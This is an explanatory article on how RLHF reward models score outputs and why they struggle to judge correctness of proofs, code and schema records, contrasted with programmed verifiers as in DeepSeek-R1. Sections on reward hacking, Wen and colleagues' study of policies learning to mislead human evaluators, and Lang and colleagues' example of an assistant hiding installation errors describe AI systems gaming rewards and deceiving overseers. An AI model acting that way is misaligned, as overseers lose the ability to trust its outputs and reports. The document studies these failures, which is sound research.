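# Limits of learned reward models in RLHF for verification and complex structured outputs

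## How RLHF scores an output, and what verification asks of the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems, mainly language models, to produce outputs that people prefer. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. For a chess program, the reward can be the result of the game. Nobody has a comparable rule for scoring a helpful email or a clear explanation, so RLHF learns the reward from human judgments. The method became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one stage of a longer training process, which Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into imitation of written examples, training on preferences, and training on rewards that a program computes.

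A reward model trained on human preferences is well suited to scoring tone and helpfulness. Many researchers think it is poorly suited to judging whether something is correct, or to training models to produce proofs, programs or data records that a single error can ruin. They object to specific features of how the score is produced and how training uses it.

### From comparisons to a score

Much later work builds on a method OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help improve the language model GPT-3. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. Then, for each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine of the model's outputs from best to worst. Each ranking yields between six pairs (for four outputs) and 36 (for nine), and each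 pair records only which output the contractor preferred. Two contractors agreed on the better output about 73% of the time.

These pairs are the training data for the reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two outputs people prefer. It starts as a copy of the language model. Engineers remove the last layer, which would normally pick the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability:

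P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

This is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the choices people made. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the human choice. If the model scores the preferred output 2 points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred output 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the gradient with respect to the score difference is about seven times as large.

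The formula uses only the differences between scores. As Lambert points out, adding 100 to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand, and chose it so that the contractors' written answers averaged 0. The two outputs in a pair also answer the same prompt, so the comparisons do not determine how a score on one prompt relates to a score on another. A network that learns from many prompts may well arrive at a common scale, but the loss does not require it. A score of 3 therefore means that people would probably prefer this answer to another answer to the same prompt that scores 1, not that the answer is correct or even good.

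### Training against the score

Researchers call the model in training the policy. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With no further constraint, this would carry the policy wherever the reward model happens to output high numbers, including toward strange text unlike anything the contractors ever compared. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

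maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, E is the average over the answers that the policy writes, π is the policy and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the frozen copy. It is calculated by dividing the probability that the policy gives each answer by the probability that the frozen copy gives it, taking the logarithm, and averaging the results over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows quickly once the policy favours text that the frozen copy would rarely write. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, which is training against an imperfect score past the point where true quality starts to fall. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used a penalty of this kind in 2026.

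The constant β decides how much the penalty counts, and its effect is easy to calculate, because the objective has an exact solution. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives it in this form:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

The ideal policy is the starting policy with the probability of each answer reweighted by exp(score/β). If the starting policy is equally likely to write two answers whose scores differ by 2, the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring one about 7 times as often as the other at β = 1, about 55 times as often at β = 0.5, and nearly half a billion times as often at β = 0.1. Real training only approximates this optimum, but β serves the same purpose there: it limits how much the score can change the policy, without affecting whether the score is right.

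### Comparing answers within a group

A raw score does not reveal whether an answer was good for its prompt, since some prompts are harder than others. Ouyang and colleagues handled this with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains an additional network to predict the reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without that network and compares the policy's answers with one another. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where the policy wrote 16 answers to each question. Each answer then receives an advantage:

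advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The objective also includes a KL penalty, and a clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability.

The reward in this formula can come from a reward model or from a program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs a set of tests. Researchers call the second setup reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Suppose such a program gives 1 to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is right, it gets about +3.87 and the other 15 get about −0.26 each, so a right answer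 is reinforced more strongly when right answers are rarer.

If all 16 answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic rewards, that groups of answers with identical scores are common even when the checking is perfect, and that some training recipes filter them out.

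A learned reward model's scores, by contrast, are decimals that almost never tie, so a group of 16 wrong answers still has a best and a worst member. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies small gaps. Fifteen wrong answers that score 1.00 and one that scores 1.01 produce practically the same advantages as fifteen wrong answers and one right answer under the 0-or-1 reward. The wrong answer that scored 1.01 gets an advantage of +3.87, which pushes the policy toward it.

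### Verifiers and the errors they accept

A verifier is anything that judges whether an output is correct. Gupta and Joshi group verifiers by what they compare an output with. Some extract the final answer and match it against a reference. Others execute the output, for example by running a program on tests or checking a proof with a proof checker. Others are language models that read the output and judge it.

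Precision and recall measure how well a verifier does this. Precision is the share of passed outputs that are correct. Recall is the share of correct outputs that the verifier passes. A wrong output that it passes is an accepted error, or false positive.

Suppose a verifier reads 1,000 solutions, of which 200 are correct. It passes 180 of the correct ones and 40 of the 800 wrong ones. Its recall is 90%, its precision is 82% (180 out of 220), and it has made 40 accepted errors. If the same verifier reads 1,000 solutions to harder problems, and only 20 are correct, then at the same error rates it passes 18 correct solutions and 49 wrong ones, and its precision drops to 27%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the share of correct outputs is also known, and in reinforcement learning that share keeps shifting as the policy changes.

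At the same rates, a correct solution earns 0.90 on average and a wrong one 0.05, a gap of 0.85 where a perfect verifier would give 1. Gupta and Joshi show that, before the division by the standard deviation, such errors scale the training signal by exactly that gap, so the policy still learns, but from a somewhat weaker signal. This result assumes that the errors depend only on whether the solution is correct. If the verifier passes wrong solutions of one recognisable type, the policy can learn to write that type. The survey also notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, which includes these wrong solutions. Rejecting correct solutions discourages the policy from producing them, but accepting wrong ones trains it to produce more of them, which is usually the greater worry.

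Verification also requires a definition of "correct." A solution that reaches the right answer through a mistaken step is correct if only the final answer counts, but accepting it is an error if the reasoning must also be valid.

A preference-trained reward model fits this scheme poorly because it does not output a pass or fail. Using it as a verifier requires a cut-off score, which the training comparisons do not determine because they fix neither a zero point nor a common scale across prompts. Lambert describes a variant that avoids this problem, the outcome reward model, which learns from solutions marked correct or incorrect and outputs a probability of correctness. However, those marks depend only on the final answer, so the training does not account for errors in the reasoning.

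### Scoring a solution and scoring a verifier

Discussions of RLHF for verification conflate two training problems. In one, the policy writes a solution, and the reward has to reflect whether that solution is correct, such as whether a proof is valid. A human preference for one wrong proof over another is informative, but it doesn't show whether either proof is valid.

In other cases the policy is itself a verifier. It outputs a verdict on a solution written by another model or a person, often with a critique explaining the verdict, and the reward has to grade the verdict or the critique. The standard recipe can be used here unchanged. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors rate critiques of computer code, trained a reward model to predict the ratings, and trained a critic against that reward model.

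It is not obvious what the contractors should reward. McAleese and colleagues give the example of two critiques of the same faulty program. One describes a serious bug accurately but also makes a false claim, while the other makes no false claims but offers only two minor quibbles. Contractors therefore gave each critique separate ratings for whether it missed severe problems, whether it caught a particular bug known in advance, whether it invented bugs or nitpicked, and how helpful it was overall. For most of the training data, the contractors had inserted the known bug themselves, so they could check the critique against a fact, which made the rating less subjective.

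The other option is to reward the verdict and ignore the critique. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began this way with a model that marks mathematical proofs as 0 (fatally flawed), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors) or 1 (complete). The reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between the model's mark and an expert's mark for the same proof. A model that always answers 0.5 would get at least half the full reward on every proof. Shao and colleagues worried more that the model could give a flawed proof the right low mark, cite flaws that do not exist, and still get the full reward. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which concerns a verifier for images, raises a similar objection to rewarding only a right-or-wrong verdict, since a model can get a high reward by guessing or relying on superficial patterns. For instance, if 70% of the training examples are wrong, always answering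 "wrong" earns an average reward of 0.7.

A reward based on the verdict is easy to compute but doesn't assess the critique. Assessing the critique requires a judge who can tell real flaws from invented ones, which is much of the skill the training was meant to produce.

### Outputs that one error can invalidate

A structured output is one whose parts must fit together for it to be valid. One bad part can make the whole output invalid, whereas an essay with one bad sentence is still a decent essay.

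Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A correct Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even writes the numbers as 2m and 2n and their sum as 2(m + n). A careless version writes both numbers as 2m and gets 4m. Its conclusion is true and it reads well, but Lean rejects it because it covers only the case where the two numbers are equal. When Lean does accept a proof, it certifies only the formal statement, as Gupta and Joshi stress, and that statement may not capture the intended problem.

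Lambert's example of a program with tests is a short function that computes Fibonacci numbers. It returns n when n is less than 2, and otherwise returns the sum of the two previous Fibonacci numbers. Three tests check that inputs of 0, 1 and 10 give 0, 1 and 55. If "less than 2" is changed to "at most 2", a one-character slip, the function still passes for 0 and 1 but returns 89 for 10. The faulty program gets 0 under an all-or-nothing reward and two thirds under partial credit. With only the first two tests, it would have been an accepted error with full marks.

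The third case is a record that must follow a schema, which formally specifies the fields the record must have and what each may contain. A schema for invoices might require a date in a fixed format, a three-letter currency code, a list of items with prices, and a total that is a number. If the model writes the total as "1,240 euros", the record fails and the accounting software cannot load it. If it writes 1240 when the items add up to 1420, the record passes this schema even though the total is wrong. Checks on form alone are also common in training. Shao and colleagues gave their proof-marking model a format reward that tests only for a set phrase and a mark in the expected place.

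Longer outputs make this harder. If each step of a proof has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, a 100-step proof has only about a 37% chance of being free of errors. A reader who judges such proofs by overall impression will still rate nearly all of them as nearly perfect.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the intended quality stays the same or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the gap between any practical reward and the goal that reward is meant to capture. That paper and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) both apply the term to learned scores and programmed checks.

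## The case that preference scores cannot stand in for correctness

Any practical reward falls short of its goal somewhere, but the argument against preference scores is that they fall short most seriously when the goal is correctness. Wang and colleagues make the general argument that a reward model compresses the many things developers want from an output, such as truth, tone and safety, into one number, so outputs that differ in important ways can get the same score. If a valid proof and a fabricated one get the same score, nothing in training favours the valid one, and the fabricated one is usually easier to produce. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training because of a related concern about reward hacking.

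A reward model that compresses several qualities into one score could in principle keep truth and discard tone. People who make the argument therefore add that human raters reward what looks right, that a blended score hides the one error that ruins a structured output, and that raters cannot properly grade a model whose job is to find errors. The evidence for these claims is uneven.

### Raters approve what looks right

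In RLHF, the reward model learns about correctness only through human raters, who judge it imperfectly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training against such a reward produces incorrect outputs that convince people as well as score highly with the reward model.

In the reading comprehension task, the policy received a question about a long passage and two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. Wen and colleagues ran this task with two reward models. One was trained on human judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models.

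The other task was programming. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's tests, an average of 34. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule to imitate human raters. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 for passing the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two humans.

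Freelancers then judged the reading answers and students judged the programs, on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an output came from before or after training. They had 3 minutes for an answer and 10 minutes for a program, and the students could run the programs on tests of their own. True accuracy barely moved in any of the three settings, but the human verdicts changed a great deal:

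| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On these, the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which led the students to rely on tests. Its wrong programs often passed every test a student thought of. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose, and acceptance of wrong outputs grew much less.

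The reading results are in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models were never given the passage. They scored only the question, the two answers and the argument, so their scores could depend on little besides how plausible the argument sounded. The policy was given a shortened passage, cut from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as not containing enough to settle the question. In the reproduction by Chandna and colleagues, the trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

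Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

In the LessWrong version of the critique, the original team replies that popular reinforcement learning software often truncates text and that many companies cannot afford to train on long inputs. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters with little time cannot check a long source.

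That is a fair description of some raters, but given the critique, the reading experiment is still no longer good evidence that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It supports the narrower claim that a policy learns to argue convincingly when it cannot find the right answer and is trained on a score that does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This is consistent with the argument against preference scores for tasks that raters cannot judge reliably. The repaired experiment is evidence against that argument for tasks they can.

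The critique has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also ran a version with the newer policy model that kept the original flaws, so the reward model could not see the passage and the policy saw only part of it. Accuracy stayed close to chance. They report no reward hacking in that version, but they count it only when the reward rises and accuracy falls. Under the broader definition, a rising reward with flat accuracy would also qualify.

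The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. But the experiment didn't use a learned reward model. It shows that training against the quick checks people tend to make produces programs that pass those checks, which is relevant to preference data but doesn't directly test a preference score.

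*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) proves that the problem can arise even with careful raters. In the paper's model, a rater sees only part of what the policy did, such as a log of its work, and forms a belief about the rest. The rater then compares outputs by their expected value under that belief. With unlimited data, RLHF recovers this expected value, so it favours the policy that looks best to the rater.

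Let J be a policy's true average value, and J_obs the average value that the rater would assign to it. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates the policy's results, and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates them. Then:

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

When the policy that looks best and the policy that is best are each suboptimal by the other's standard, the one that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J. The left side is therefore larger for that policy, so the right side must be too, which requires a larger E⁺ or a smaller E⁻. Lang and colleagues call the larger E⁺ deceptive inflation, because the policy gains approval by leading the rater to overestimate it. They call the smaller E⁻ overjustification, because the policy sacrifices real value to keep the rater from underestimating it. They prove that at least one of these must occur if what happened fully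 determines what the rater sees.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a failed installation is worth −2 if the error is visible and −5 if it is hidden, because the user discovers a hidden error later. If the log contains no message, the assistant either hid a failure or never attempted the installation, which is worth 0. A rater who puts the probability of hiding at p values the silent log at −5p. That is better than −2 whenever p is below 0.4, so a trusting rater trains the assistant to hide its errors. A rater who reads only the opening and conclusion of a long proof, and assumes that the middle is fine, is in much the same position.

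Lang and colleagues tested whether RLHF could correct for what the rater doesn't see, using four small simulations with an artificial rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard RLHF missed the best policy every time, and the corrected version found it three times, once by luck. In the case where the corrected version failed, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so comparing logs cannot show how much the rater minds the suppression.

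The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is or how often the two policies differ. The problem disappears if raters can see everything relevant and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The claim that raters reward appearances is therefore strong for outputs that people cannot check in the time they have, but much weaker for others.

### One fatal error in fifty steps

Suppose the raters do see everything. A single score may still suit correctness badly, because validity is all-or-nothing and the score blends many qualities.

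If each step of a 50-step output is independently right with probability 0.98, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The chance of exactly one wrong step is about 37%, so outputs with a single flaw are slightly more common than valid ones.

Suppose the reward is the share of correct steps plus a style bonus. Before the bonus, a valid output scores 1.00 and an output with one fatal flaw scores 0.98. A style bonus of 0.03 raises the flawed output to 1.01, above a valid output with no bonus. If every output's style bonus varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.03, the flawed output outscores the valid one in about 32% of pairs. Multiplying the step scores instead would give the valid output 1 and the flawed output 0, a gap too large for a small style bonus to close.

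Style is also easier to learn than getting 50 steps right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the same problem with a programmed reward. Engineers sometimes add a small reward for correct formatting to a larger reward for the right answer, so that a weak model has something to learn from at first. The guide warns that the model learns only the formatting, so its reward rises while its accuracy does not improve.

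The arithmetic in the 50-step example is right, but it assumes that a reward model averages over steps, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not require. If the training data contained many pairs of nearly identical outputs, one of them ruined by an error, and raters always chose the sound one, the loss would push the network towards a sharp drop in score at the first fatal error. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends that benchmarks test whether two answers with almost the same wording get clearly different scores when only one is correct. The 50-step example therefore shows how a score could fail, but whether real reward models fail this way is an empirical question.

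### How often reward models pick the correct answer

RewardBench (2024), the most widely used test of reward models for several years, checks whether a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Scores are now so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates good models from very good ones, as *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes. More seriously, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF.

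*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to *RewardBench*. In most of it, a reward model scores four answers to a prompt and passes if the one correct answer gets the highest score, so guessing yields 25%. Two of its six parts come close to verification. The mathematics part has one right answer and three wrong ones for each problem, and the team checked every example by hand. The part on precise instructions asks for answers that obey a rule a program can check, such as avoiding the letter u. By comparison, the safety part tests whether the reward model favours the right choice between helping and refusing, and the focus part whether it favours answers that stay on topic.

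| Model | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Factuality | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 77.6% | 84.6% | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 37.2% | 70.0% | 78.5% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 41.9% | 69.9% | 74.1% | 96.4% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge | 61.9% | 89.8% | 75.5% | 88.1% | 80.5% |

The first three are reward models, and the Skywork model had the highest average in the published ranking. All three recognise safe and relevant answers almost perfectly but do much worse when a rule determines whether an answer is right, as one would expect if preference training captures tone and relevance better than correctness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model that can reason before it answers, scored 12 points higher than the Skywork model on mathematics and 18 points lower on focus.

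These figures still suggest that preference scores carry some information about correctness. A reward model that picks the right answer out of four 78% of the time would prefer the right answer to a single wrong one about 92% of the time, if the three comparisons were independent. They probably aren't, so this is a rough estimate. Malik and colleagues also had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests, including mathematics and coding. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the answers it chose was 0.87. A good reward model is therefore clearly useful for selecting among a few finished answers.

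A reward model's benchmark score does not reliably predict how good a policy it will produce in RLHF. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO using 17 reward models. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some of the highest scorers did poorly because they came from a different model family than the policy.

Scores have risen since 2025. *R-Align* (2026) tests generative reward models, which are language models that write an assessment before giving a verdict. Most score around 90% on RewardBench 2, but they often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Scores are lower on JudgeBench, a 2024 benchmark of paired answers that, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), emphasizes factual and logical correctness more than taste. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* reports about 64% for GPT-4o and for leading reward models, where guessing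 yields 50%. Researchers have also begun to test longer outputs. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a long-form version of RewardBench that measures how a response's length and the position of an error in it affect the verdict.

Formal proofs provide the closest test of the 50-step example. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) pairs 250 valid Lean proofs with invalid ones of five kinds: proofs with a single changed detail, proofs with comments defending a false step, Python code in place of a proof, proofs with mistakes typical of language models, and long, sophisticated-looking proofs that are wrong. A judge passes a pair only if it prefers the valid proof in both orders of presentation, so random guessing yields 25%.

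Ulusan and colleagues break down results by type of error for five judges trained on preference data. The judges rejected Python code in 80% to 100% of pairs, which requires only noticing that it is the wrong language. They chose the valid proof in 16% to 44% of pairs when the wrong proof had a single changed detail, and in 0% to 22% when the wrong proof was long. Results below 25% partly reflect position bias, since a judge that always picks the first proof fails every pair. Even so, the judges did worst when a wrong proof looked most impressive or took the most careful reading to refute. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, scored 59.8% overall. Stronger models have since replaced it and would probably score higher.

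One result counts against the critics of preference data. Judges trained on preferences mostly did better than models trained to write Lean proofs, which had learned partly from a proof checker's verdicts. The best preference-trained judge scored 44.4% overall, while the best prover scored 24.4%. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that the provers never learned to spot errors because they had trained only on correct proofs. Comparing good outputs with bad ones seems to teach some skill in evaluation that writing valid proofs does not.

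### When the policy is the verifier

CriticGPT, the code critic that McAleese and colleagues trained at OpenAI, is the main counterexample to the argument that RLHF cannot produce a verifier better than its raters. According to that argument, when the policy writes critiques, raters have to find the errors themselves to know whether a critique has found them.

McAleese and colleagues trained a GPT-4-class model to critique code with standard RLHF, except that the contractors had planted most of the bugs themselves and so knew what a critique should find. The contractors described each planted bug as if they had caught it in a code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.

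Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on programs with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on programs with naturally occurring bugs. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent around 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues estimate, by what they call naive extrapolation, that a model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to miss as few inserted bugs.

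People can train a verifier that finds more errors than they do, because judging a critique is easier than writing one, at least for a rater who already knows where the bug is. That knowledge seems to have been essential. When McAleese and colleagues trained other critics only on unmodified programs, where nobody had planted a bug, contractors agreed less about which critiques were better, and the critics performed far worse in automated evaluations.

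Raters can also use a known bug only to check whether the critique found it, not whether the critique's other complaints are real. CriticGPT was better than people at finding bugs, but it invented many more bugs and made many more trivial complaints than they did, though fewer than ChatGPT without the special training.

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to catch the real bug, but also more likely to contain a false claim. To adjust this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest total of its reward-model score plus a bonus for each passage it flagged. A larger bonus made the chosen critiques more comprehensive but less accurate. The researchers don't know which setting would be best for collecting RLHF data. Human reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could delete them, caught about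 as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

The same paper contains some of the best evidence that ordinary raters miss errors. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Some of that difference may come from persuasion, since contractors who overlook real errors could also accept errors that CriticGPT invented.

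CriticGPT is therefore a counterexample to the claim that RLHF cannot train a useful verifier. Its results still support the worry behind that claim, because preferences worked when the contractors had a fact to check against but less well when they had to rely on impressions.

### Experts, tools and reference answers

Defenders of preference data can reply that these problems come mostly from hurried raters. A developer can hire experts, let them run code or search for sources, and show them a reference answer.

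Experience and tools help human reviewers less than one might hope, since CriticGPT outperformed contractors who had both. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to missing knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs. More time and better-matched experts would address the first two causes, but the difficulty will grow as models take on harder problems.

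The evidence for giving raters reference material is stronger. Contractors agreed more about critiques when they could see a description of the known bug. In the repaired reading experiment, a setup that included a reward model trained on general preferences raised accuracy by 23 points once the model could see the passage. In Lang and colleagues' terms, sources and tools let the rater observe more, which reduces the difference between how good an output looks and how good it is.

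However, reference answers exist only for problems that somebody has already solved. For many of those problems, a program can compare the model's answer with the reference directly, so a learned score is less useful. A learned score is still useful for outputs such as critiques and informal proofs, where a reference covers only part of what needs checking.

A comparison records only which output the rater prefers, even when the rater is an expert. An expert's preference between two invalid proofs doesn't reveal that both are invalid, and a preference between two valid ones may depend only on style. Developers can avoid both problems by asking experts whether each proof is valid, as they do when training verifiers on expert-graded proofs, but the training data are then correctness judgments rather than preferences.

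## The case for rewarding with programs and proof checkers

A reward model trained on experts' verdicts predicts a fact, such as whether a proof is valid. If a program can determine that fact directly, there is little reason to train a network to predict it. A test suite, for example, runs the policy's code, so the policy can't increase its reward by making the code look tidier or the explanation more persuasive.

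This advantage grows as training goes on. A reward model learns from outputs that an earlier model wrote, and its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from those outputs, which is why RLHF uses a KL penalty. An answer key does not have this problem, because 55 is the tenth Fibonacci number whichever policy writes it. Developers can therefore let the policy move much further. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a KL coefficient β of only 0.001. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek also replaced the frozen copy used in the penalty with the current policy, so the penalty did not keep the policy near its original starting point.

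A check can also work where human judgment fails. DeepSeek expects reinforcement learning to succeed at any task that a verifier can evaluate, "regardless of its complexity for humans". If that is right, these tasks don't need human raters, which removes the problem of raters approving what looks correct.

Researchers were already rewarding language models for correct answers in mathematics when the Allen Institute for AI named the method RLVR in *Tulu 3* (2024), its recipe for a family of open language models. RLVR kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gives a positive constant if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. The institute applied it after preference training, to mathematics problems and to instructions that a program can check. Scores rose on targeted tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and held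 steady on other tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, notes that this removes a stage of RLHF, since developers no longer collect comparisons or train a reward model.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek went further and left out preference training, along with the worked examples that normally come before it. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text, and trained it with two programmed rewards of equal weight. The model received the accuracy reward for a correct final answer and the format reward for putting its reasoning between two set tags. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

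DeepSeek decided against using two kinds of neural reward model for reasoning tasks. Outcome-based models score the finished answer, while process reward models score each step of a solution. DeepSeek had observed that neural reward models are vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and it wanted to avoid the extra computation and complexity of retraining them. These reasons are connected because a developer who finds the policy exploiting a reward model can retrain that model on the policy's latest outputs, but may have to do so repeatedly as the policy exploits new weaknesses.

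Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. That makes about 5.3 million scored answers, far more than a team of contractors could compare. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students in which every answer is a number, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, or to 86.7% when taking the most common of several answers. Both final scores are well above the average human competitor's. The model's answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, although no reward was given specifically for using them.

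Later models have beaten these scores, but the rise is still the standard evidence for RLVR because the reward did little more than compare answers with a key. The rise shows that such a reward can be enough, but not that a learned reward would have failed.

### Preference rewards in the last 400 steps

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. To build a more usable model, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages: imitation of a few thousand readable examples, reinforcement learning with programmed rewards, imitation of about 800,000 examples, and a second round of reinforcement learning. At first, DeepSeek used a program even to reward readability, based on the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but made its coding slightly worse.

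The second round added two learned reward models for general requests, while mathematics, coding and logic problems kept their programmed rewards. One model learned helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek used its own model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than people to choose the better answer in each pair. The other reward model learned from answers to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe.

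This round lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking. Supplementary section B.5 of *DeepSeek-R1* includes a chart from training with the helpfulness reward model, in which the reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, declines. DeepSeek's explanation is that if the reward model has systematic biases, the policy learns to write what that model rates highly instead of what people want.

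The chart is good evidence for keeping preference training short, but weaker evidence against using learned rewards for reasoning. This reward model scored helpfulness, while the damage appeared in programming, and a policy can lose a skill that its reward does not measure even if the reward measures other things well. A reward model trained on solutions marked right or wrong might also fail, but the chart does not include one.

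DeepSeek also had good reason to keep the preference rewards for those 400 steps. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests, rose from 62.1 at the last checkpoint before this round to 87.6 in the finished model. Accuracy on AIME rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The round mixed both kinds of reward, so the gain did not come only from the preference rewards, but it was mostly on the tasks they covered.

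### How the checks work

The policy puts its final answer in an agreed place, such as a box at the end of the solution, and a program compares it with the reference answer. The comparison sometimes needs algebra, since x² + 3x − 2 and 3x − 2 + x² are the same answer. When DeepSeek filtered solutions for its readable examples, it compared expressions with SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library. DeepSeek also trained on 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each. A policy that guesses among four options gets the full reward a quarter of the time, so even with a perfect answer key, some rewards go to answers the policy didn't know.

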